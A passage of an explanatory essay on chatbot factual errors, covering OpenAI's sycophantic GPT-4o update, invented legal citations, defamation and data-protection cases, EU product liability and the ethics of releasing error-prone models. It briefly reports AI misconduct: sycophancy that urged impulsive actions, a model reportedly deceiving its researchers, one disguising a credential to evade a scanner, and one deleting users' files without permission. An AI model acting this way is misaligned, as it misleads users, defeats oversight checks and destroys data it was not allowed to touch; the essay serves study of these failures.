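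Errors were still surfacing in January 2026, when Google removed AI Overviews for two questions about the normal range for liver tests. The Guardian had found misleading information in Google's health summaries, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly different wordings of the questions could still produce an overview. Google had said in 2024 that it did not simply fix queries one by one. Removing an overview for one wording can stop an error quickly, but the company still has to find the other ways people ask the same question.

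### OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that its own testers doubted

OpenAI published two accounts of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that the update had made the model sycophantic, or too flattering and agreeable, and blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a fuller explanation published on May 2, 2025, it acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. These faults go beyond factual error, but the two overlap when a chatbot tells someone that a false belief is true.

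The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding a model for their approval can teach it to agree too much.

OpenAI then reviewed the update in four ways:

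- Offline tests, which use prepared questions, covered mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.
- Expert testers talked to the model to judge whether it behaved as OpenAI intended. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off.
- Online experiments gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

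OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in this process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The online experiment could not replace such a test, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that OpenAI had trained the model to win. Flattery could therefore improve the model's results while making its advice worse.

OpenAI released the update because its metrics were favourable, despite its testers' unease. Published accounts disagree about how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this update. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem and OpenAI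 gave their warning too little weight.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had enough evidence of a problem to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. The episode lasted about five days, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

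OpenAI replaced the faulty update with the earlier March version, which also had problems. Internally, it called the two versions HH and GG respectively. Altman had described "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI told users that GG had "more balanced responses", which was presumably true compared with HH but did not mean that the problem was gone.

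The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases show why a fast rollback is an incomplete remedy if the earlier version has a milder form of the same fault. They do not measure the harm done by HH, which was available for only a few days, and ChatGPT may not have caused every crisis.

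### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's most important admission for factual errors was that it had until then used tests of hallucination and deception "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". This fits its decision to release o3 the same month even though o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 on one of OpenAI's tests. The company now promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when online experiments looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

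OpenAI added tests for sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card, published that August, reports that the everyday version of GPT-5 scored nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o on prepared conversations. In early online experiments, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The online result is more informative because OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy directly in real conversations, instead of inferring from users' approval that the model was behaving well. Outside researchers found that GPT-5 responded better to mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

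The company has also become more open about small updates. In 2025 it published system cards only for big launches, but its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 came with a card that disclosed several regressions.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to block launches. It made the kind of decision it had promised in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model, Gangwar reports, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. But a month earlier it had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a significant regression on simulated conversations about self-harm, because online experiments showed no increase in bad replies. In both April 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI released a model after an online experiment looked good, even though other evidence looked worse.

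OpenAI's 2026 decision was the stronger of the two because the company was looking for undesirable replies in its experiments, which is much better evidence of safety than a count of satisfied users. It had also promised only to consider such problems as reasons to block a launch, not to cancel every model with a regression. But it had not explained why the two kinds of evidence disagreed when it released Sol, so the promise left it a good deal of discretion.

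Commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The GPT-4o update had also brought more users back each day, although a company can pursue growth by making its answers more accurate.

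### How reported errors become test questions

OpenAI collects some of the conversations that users flagged for factual errors into a test set for later models. Developers of other software similarly add a test for each bug they fix, so that they will notice if it returns.

This use of feedback is safer than using it as a reward, which helped cause the GPT-4o problem. A model trained to avoid thumbs-down ratings learns to avoid answers that people dislike, including true ones. The factual test uses complaints only to choose conversations, and the grader judges whether the new answer is correct, so a user who wrongly objects to a true statement does not teach the model to deny it.

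But an error enters this test set only if somebody notices and reports it. OpenAI does not state, in its description of the set, what share of conversations users flag or how many errors they miss. Without those figures, nobody can work out the total number of errors from the number of reports.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can distort measured progress. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which users flag 20%, and 50 plausible ones, of which they flag 2%. The test set then contains ten obvious errors and one plausible one. Assume a new model repeats every error its developer has not fixed.

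| | Errors in ordinary use | Expected errors on the test set | Improvement in use | Improvement on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 11 | | |
| New model, half the obvious errors fixed | 75 | 6 | 25% | 45% |
| New model, half the plausible errors fixed | 75 | 10.5 | 25% | 5% |

Both new models make the same number of errors in ordinary use, but the first does much better on the test. The second probably does more good, because users are more likely to believe the plausible errors it avoids. A developer that relied on this test would have a reason to fix the errors that users already catch.

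A set of errors reported by users could easily miss mistakes like the misleading liver-test summaries, because patients who look up the normal range usually don't already know it. Experts would catch more of these mistakes by checking randomly chosen answers. OpenAI's factuality-heavy prompts also help, because the company doesn't rely on users' reports to choose them.

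## Warnings to users and legal liability

Developers also warn users in advance, because by the time monitoring finds an error, some people have already believed it. They use the warning as part of their justification for release, arguing that a company can responsibly offer a model that makes mistakes if users know this and can check the answers that matter. However, a warning can protect only people who see it and change what they do as a result.

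### Forms of warning and their effects

Developers warn or restrict users in several ways:

- A standing notice. A line under ChatGPT's chat box tells users that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information.
- Terms of use. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate answers for accuracy and tell them not to rely on the service as a sole source of truth.
- Links to sources, which let users compare an answer with a web page.
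- Uncertainty in the answer itself, such as "I'm not sure, but".
- Bans on some uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

A notice that is the same for every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose five of a model's 100 answers are wrong. Someone who follows the notice has to check all 100, an average of 20 checks for each error found. If the model expresses doubt about ten answers, and three of the five errors are among them, the user can find those three with ten checks. The other two errors become more dangerous, because the user may trust those answers when the model has expressed no doubt about them.

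Experiments suggest that general warnings have some effect. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of answers that were true, slightly false or badly wrong. A warning about possible inaccuracies helped them detect the false answers without significantly lowering their trust in the true ones. But the participants had just read the warning, and their task was to judge accuracy. Someone who sees the same warning under a chat box every day, and is trying to get other work done, will probably pay less attention to it.

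Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) got a less encouraging result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They had 400 people answer logic and estimation problems alone, then showed them a model's advice with one of three aids, including a disclaimer. The aids made people less likely to accept bad advice, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. When a model is usually right, general distrust can lead users to reject many correct answers. If 95 of a model's 100 answers are right and a warning makes users reject a fifth of them all, right and wrong alike, they avoid one error but lose 19 right answers.

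Expressing doubt about a particular answer seems to work better when the wording is direct. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with a fictional AI search engine. When it expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's ordinary answers, and trusted longer explanations more even when they were no more accurate. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

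Links to sources help users who follow them, but few people do. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), participants relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults, who clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Answers with sources can also be wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

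### Invented citations in court filings

Warnings should work better on lawyers than on almost anyone else. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources, they can look up a case in minutes, and courts punish those who don't. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

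Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, notes that errors in AI-assisted legal briefs have persisted despite courts' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Pfefferkorn also mentions reports that specialised legal tools make more mistakes than their makers suggest. A judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

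Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, provides the main count of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually citations. It also includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It listed 1,455 decisions on May 17, 2026, and 2,334 when Charlotin spoke to the ABA Journal for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), published on November 23.

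Many of these people were not lawyers. UNC Law Library counted 1,058 US cases at the start of June, about 60% of which involved people representing themselves. But cases involving lawyers have also multiplied. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, which the legal software company Vaquill AI compiles from Charlotin's data, lists 14 such US decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

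The number of cases in Charlotin's database has fallen each quarter in 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. It is probably real but smaller than it looks. The database now has 944 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave its total as 712 at the end of December. Charlotin must therefore have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for the latest quarters are likely to grow in the same way.

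Nobody can use this database to calculate how often warnings fail, because it leaves out both invented citations that no one noticed and lawyers who checked the AI's answers. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, given how widely people use AI in legal work. But the cases do show that a warning can fail even when the reader knows the risk, can easily check the answers and could lose their career over a mistake.

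Some people may not realise they are relying on a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search, according to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee had counted about 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by then, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

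### Walters v. OpenAI

A warning may protect the developer in court even if it fails to prevent an error. The first US test was a defamation suit against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced an invented summary that accused Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026).

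OpenAI argued for a very broad defence. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company pointed to its disclaimers and suggested that ChatGPT's output could never count as a statement of fact because it is probabilistic. Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, but on grounds more specific to the case. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), these were that the statement was not defamatory, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had suffered no damage.

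The disclaimers contributed to the first two. On the first, Cason asked whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly that ChatGPT makes mistakes. An AEI commentary points out that ChatGPT had also told him it could not open the link he provided and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and within 90 minutes he established that it had done so here. The general disclaimers were therefore only part of the evidence, and the ruling does not settle what would have happened if a less experienced reader had believed the accusation.

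Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. He was challenging the release decision itself, and Cason rejected the argument. She wrote that under such a rule a developer, however careful, "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every mistake. That would be strict liability, or liability without fault. Walters had also offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently.

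Cason treated Walters as a public figure on this subject, so he would also have had to prove actual malice. In US law this means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. She cited OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users as evidence against actual malice, so here the warnings counted as a sign of the company's care whether or not they had worked.

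Goldman considers the suit so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in suing. He also worries about judging developers by industry standards, because OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets its own. A clinic at New York University's law school had urged the court to ask instead whether OpenAI could have used an alternative design that would have prevented the false statement, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025). Under that test, a developer that could have trained its model to abstain from unsupported accusations against named people would have to explain why it had not, and a disclaimer under the chat box would be a weak defense.

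### The suits against Google and Meta

No US court appears to have held an AI developer liable for a hallucination after a full trial, but recent plaintiffs have got further than Walters. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias, so the court never ruled on its liability.

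Starbuck then sued Google over false accusations of sexual crimes, among other things. Google responded that hallucinations are a well-known problem of all language models, which it discloses and works to reduce. In July 2026, it lost its bid to have the case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling only lets the suit continue, and Starbuck may still have to prove actual malice. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses his "sensational" theory for proving it, in which a chatbot allegedly revealed what its maker knew. A model that invents facts about Starbuck could also invent facts about Google, so its output is weak evidence of what anyone at the company knew.

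James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence and attributed this to a Wikipedia article that did not contain the claim. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his suit proceed in September 2026. Keene's amended complaint of October 14 alleges that false statements kept appearing until at least late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) notes that he has yet to prove these claims and that Google had not responded to the new complaint by the following day.

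When ChatGPT accused Walters, OpenAI knew that the model sometimes made errors but didn't know that this particular accusation was false. If Keene's account is right, Google did know that a particular statement was false. A general disclaimer does much less to excuse a company that repeats an accusation after its target has objected.

### The Munich ruling

A warning is meant for the user, but a false accusation harms the person accused, who did not choose to use the model, may never have seen the warning, and can't check answers given to strangers. If 1,000 potential customers read that a builder is a fraud, even a warning that persuades 80% of them to check or disregard the claim leaves 200 who believe it.

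A German court dealt with a case about a Google AI Overview on May 28, 2026. When someone searched Google for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview answered yes and listed the publisher's supposed tricks, including subscription traps. It also associated the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies. The publisher and subsidiary said under oath that they had no connection to those companies, and none of the pages the overview linked to mentioned one. Their lawyers complained to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used, referred them to an online form, and asked for more information three weeks later.

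In LG München I (2026), the court treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine does not have to act on other people's pages until someone reports an obvious violation. The court declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews because Google controls the algorithm and can compare a summary with its sources. It added that people do not need such summaries to use the internet, and that Google had not substantiated its claim that liability would make AI in search impossible.

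Google argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI and can follow the links. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not normally free its author from liability. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which has to be acceptable on its own because many people read no further. It also noted that a summary would lose much of its claimed usefulness if everyone had to check all the links behind it. The overviews contained no notice that they might be unreliable, so the court did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would be a defence, but its reasoning suggests that it would be unlikely to succeed as one.

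LG München I also reasoned that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, those affected could be left without a remedy, because the owners of the linked websites had not made the false statements. It therefore ordered Google to stop making most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The overview had since changed, but the court did not consider that enough because the algorithm might produce the same claims again.

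The ruling is narrower than headlines such as *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) might suggest. It is a preliminary injunction, which requires no proof of fault and awards no damages. The court rejected two of the publishers' requests, one because they had not shown that the statement in question was false. Google told reporters the decision was not final, and Security Management reports that the company will appeal. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats the case as part of an emerging debate in the German courts.

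### The accuracy principle in data protection law

The Munich publishers could not use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it protects people, not companies. Individuals can use it regardless of what readers believed. Article 5 requires whoever processes personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay.

The privacy organisation noyb has tested this in two complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it, which would also have blocked other information about him. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, came after ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The story correctly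 gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. A later version of ChatGPT that searched the web no longer repeated the story, though noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model.

Italy's data protection authority had raised the same problem earlier, when it blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 partly because of inaccurate information about people. It lifted the block a month later, after OpenAI had made several changes, including a way for people to request the deletion of false information about themselves. OpenAI said it was technically impossible at the time to correct such information. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal. The announced reasons were the legal basis for training, transparency, an unreported data breach and missing age checks, so the fine did not establish how accurate a chatbot has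 to be. The authority passed any continuing violations to its Irish counterpart, because OpenAI had since set up its European headquarters in Ireland.

The European Data Protection Board's taskforce on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that warning users about unreliable output helps prevent misunderstandings but is not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. If courts adopt this view, developers will need a way to remove a false statement about a person from future answers. A filter that blocks the person's name also blocks true statements about them and about anyone else with the same name.

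### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable, without proof of negligence, for physical injury and certain other losses caused by defective products. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

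Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The hypothetical cases below assume that a defect in the model caused the loss.

| What happens | Does the directive cover the damage? |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose injures a patient | Yes, as personal injury |
| A chatbot's replies cause a medically recognised mental illness | Yes, as damage to psychological health |
| An AI agent destroys someone's family photographs | Yes, as loss of private data |
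| An AI agent destroys a company's customer records | No, because the data is used professionally |
| False tax advice leads to a penalty | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A false accusation ruins someone's reputation | No |

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, so a warning can influence the decision. But the preamble states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The manufacturer also cannot exclude liability in its terms of use. Banning medical questions may not help much if the developer can foresee that people will ask them anyway.

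A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer that has published the error rate in its system card could hardly claim this, and an injured user might cite the card as evidence. But a known error rate is not automatically a defect, since the public may not be entitled to expect a general chatbot to be right every time. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's lower error rate would not be enough to prove a defect.

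Whether a false answer counts as a product defect is less certain. According to the preamble, information is not a product, and liability does not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar distinction under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is the same kind of error. The injured user could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice, whereas the chatbot's software generated the answer. Courts have yet to choose between these views under the new rules.

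## Is it responsible to release a model known to err?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it does enough good to justify its known errors. The law leaves developers a good deal of freedom in that decision, though courts decide who pays after a false answer has done damage. Much of the public case for releasing such models has come from OpenAI, whose critics include philosophers, legal scholars and its former head of policy research.

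### Learning from real use

OpenAI's best-known argument is the one for iterative deployment:

1. Tests before release cannot reveal every way in which a model will fail.
2. A developer that watches people use the model can find these failures and correct them.
3. Each model resembles the next closely enough for the lessons to carry over.
4. Releasing a model with some faults therefore makes later models safer than keeping it in the laboratory would.

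The claim that models resemble their successors comes from OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden leap, which would have left little to learn from weaker systems. It now expected a long series of improvements, and concluded that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In its latest detailed statement, from July 2026, OpenAI put more weight on precautions. It wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers also have to monitor models closely in use and be able to interrupt their work, suspend access or restore an earlier version.

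There is good evidence that tests miss problems. OpenAI's tests did not show how its long-running model would behave in limited use inside the company. For example, the model split a login credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running, which got it past a scanner that looked for credentials. But the company found the problem without offering the model to the public, so the example is a much stronger argument for a small, closely watched trial than for a general release.

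Robert Trager of the University of Oxford doubts that lessons from earlier models always carry over. He thinks iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, which may not be practical for OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, argues in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that if a system has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent it, because nobody could learn from that mistake. OpenAI's 2025 post partly anticipates both points. It calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive, and says the company may limit a riskier system to trusted users or release only tools the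 system has developed.

MIRI's objection does not apply to most factual errors, such as a wrong date in a chatbot's answer, because society can survive them. But smaller harms can also be irreversible. According to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), several developers reported that the model had deleted important files and databases without permission, after OpenAI had warned of possible risks. OpenAI could learn from these incidents, but users without backups would still have lost their data.

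The main difficulty with ordinary factual errors is finding them, since users mostly report the obvious ones. The case for iterative deployment is convincing when the developer checks a random sample of answers itself, uses the results, and keeps the trial no larger than necessary.

### Time for society to adapt

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also argues that people and institutions come to understand AI partly by experiencing it, and that they will adjust better gradually, while the stakes are fairly low, than all at once. If so, developers should release a series of imperfect models instead of holding everything back until they have a nearly perfect one. OpenAI keeps this idea in its 2026 principles, writing that society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", as quoted in Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026).

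One objection is that people may adapt by becoming dependent. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) describes a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, people may rely on it too heavily to change it. Students and office workers could come to depend on chatbots long before anyone has measured how this affects their knowledge.

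Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, nevertheless considers gradual introduction a good answer to the dilemma, provided that someone monitors the effects and society can still switch to something else. He draws on Karl Popper, who recommended trying out social changes in a limited part of society and learning from the mistakes. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, which seems too many for the limited trial Popper recommended.

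The evidence that people are adapting to false answers is mixed. Courts are finding fewer invented citations, but Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they found out it had been wrong. More time with a flawed model may therefore teach people to handle its obvious errors but not to spot plausible ones.

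### The cost of waiting

A third argument for release is that delay is harmful too. Models already help people and a better model would help them more, so a developer needs a good reason to withhold it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI wrote that AI was already accelerating scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. The company considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI, although it proposed limits on superintelligence in the same post.

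Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's 2025 post for suggesting that people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they act on a concern, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". The post presented the slow release of GPT-2 as the product of an outdated view of AI. Brundage, who was closely involved in that release, replied that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, exactly as iterative deployment requires. The company has since moved closer to his account. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports that Altman still considers the fears about GPT-2 overblown but credits the episode with leading to iterative deployment.

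People usually keep the old model while they wait for the new one, so a fair estimate of what they lose by waiting counts only the difference between the two. For example, suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, of which 5% are false. Its replacement will probably have an error rate of 4%, but there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault will raise the rate to 8%. Two more weeks of tests would show whether it has the fault.

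- If the new model is sound, the delay results in 14 million false answers that an immediate release would have avoided. Since the chance of this is 90%, the expected cost is 12.6 million false answers.
- If the model is faulty, the tests prevent 3 million extra false answers for every day that the fault would have gone unnoticed. Since the chance of this is 10%, the expected gain is 300,000 per day.

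The tests are worthwhile if the fault would have gone unnoticed for more than 42 days. Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days, so two weeks of tests for an equally conspicuous fault would not be worthwhile in this example. A fault that makes answers wrong but plausible could easily go unnoticed for months. The calculation counts all false answers as equally harmful, so a developer that expects some of them to injure people should be willing to test for longer.

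### The freedom to use an imperfect tool

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that adults may take risks with their own interests, and that others should usually warn them instead of stopping them. By this argument, developers may offer chatbots to anyone who wants them, because developers admit that their models make mistakes and an adult may reasonably prefer a quick answer that is usually right to no answer. Altman (2026) expresses a related ideal in *Our principles*, writing that AI will give people more capability and agency. According to The Decoder, he also accepts that OpenAI may eventually have to weigh this empowerment against society's resilience.

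One objection is that many users do not know what they are choosing. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) compare companies' promises with their disclaimers. Microsoft likened its Bing chatbot to a research assistant and offered users "an actual answer", but elsewhere told them to double-check the facts before acting on its responses. In 2023 ChatGPT's notice warned of inaccurate information about "people, places or facts". By May 2024 OpenAI had replaced this with a more general statement that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Neither notice indicated how often errors occurred. Some users are also minors. In 2023 OpenAI allowed children as young as 13 to use its systems with a parent's approval (SiliconANGLE, *Amid 'hallucinations,' OpenAI details how it's striving to improve the accuracy*, 2023).

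Defenders of free choice can reply that users need better information. A developer could show error rates by subject inside the product, or let users choose between a cautious version and one that guesses more. Someone looking for ideas for a novel could then accept more errors than someone checking a contract. This would answer much of the objection for people who risk only their own time or money, but it would not help others affected by the errors, such as the other party to the contract.

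### Experimenting on the public

Nolan reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, accused OpenAI of "reckless experimenting on the public" and said that no other industry could do the same. He seems to reason that OpenAI is running an experiment, because it learns about its models by watching people use them, and that experiments need their subjects' consent. Few people who ask ChatGPT a question think they have agreed to take part in an experiment.

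Chaudhry exaggerates the contrast with other industries. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, points out that Apple could launch the iPhone without the decade of trials a new cancer drug would have needed, although the social effects of smartphones were uncertain at the time. Van de Poel also sees new technologies as social experiments but rejects individual consent as the test of whether they are acceptable. Nobody can identify and ask everyone a technology might affect. Each person asked would also have a veto, however large the benefits to others, and would often have to decide without knowing the risks.

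He replaces individual consent with 16 conditions adapted from medical ethics. The table applies eight of them to factual errors by a general chatbot that its developer hosts.

| Van de Poel's condition | Does a typical release meet it? |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks remains | Partly. Developers test first, but they could check more answers before widening access |
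| Someone monitors the risks | Partly. Complaints reveal obvious errors better than plausible ones |
| Someone can adapt or stop the experiment | Yes, as long as the developer has not published the weights |
| The subjects are informed | Partly. They see a general notice without an error rate |
| A democratically legitimate body has approved it | Usually not. The US government reviewed GPT-5.6 because of its hacking abilities |
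| The subjects can withdraw | Users can, but people about whom the model makes false statements cannot |
| Vulnerable people are protected or benefit particularly | Partly. Developers have rules for conversations about self-harm, but a general notice protects few people from false facts |
| Harm is reversible, or the victims receive compensation | Often not, and courts are still working out when developers must pay |

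Failing one of van de Poel's conditions does not prove that a release is wrong, because he offers them as a basis for debate and accepts that a stronger moral reason can override any of them. But his condition on benefits is too lenient for known errors. He wrote the framework for technologies whose dangers are largely unknown, so he asks only that people can reasonably expect some social benefit. Medical researchers have to show that the expected benefits outweigh the risks. Developers know their models' measured error rates before launch, so it is fair to expect a similar comparison from them for these errors.

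Developers can soon count a model's false answers, but they cannot yet know what a generation of relying on chatbots will do to public knowledge. Van de Poel observes a similar gap in nuclear power, where engineers have more than 50 years of experience in running power stations but hardly any that bears on storing the waste for 10,000 years.

### Harm to people who never used the model

Even fully informed users can accept risks only for themselves. In 2023, according to SiliconANGLE, ChatGPT accused a law professor of sexually harassing a student and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. The professor gained nothing from the answer and had no chance to refuse the risk.

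Van de Poel's conditions on fairness and compensation suggest that a developer may expose people to a risk for the benefit of others only if those exposed agree to it, share in the benefits, or can get compensation. People whom a chatbot falsely accuses often meet none of these conditions, so by this standard a release that exposes them to such accusations treats them unfairly.

The difficulty with this argument is that almost every useful source of information sometimes harms people who don't use it. Newspapers print false accusations, and doctors act on mistaken textbooks. A model can also benefit people who never use it. Expert reviewers found fewer treatment errors in the patient records of Penda Health clinicians who had advice from GPT-4o.

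A lower average error rate does not help a person who is falsely accused. A newspaper can print a correction and take the article off its website, whereas OpenAI told one complainant that it could not correct his date of birth. The argument therefore supports a narrower demand than a ban on flawed models. Developers should train a model to abstain when it has no good source for an accusation against a named person, and should have a working way to correct errors before they release it. Users would lose some true answers about public figures' misconduct, but most could find those in the news.

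### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

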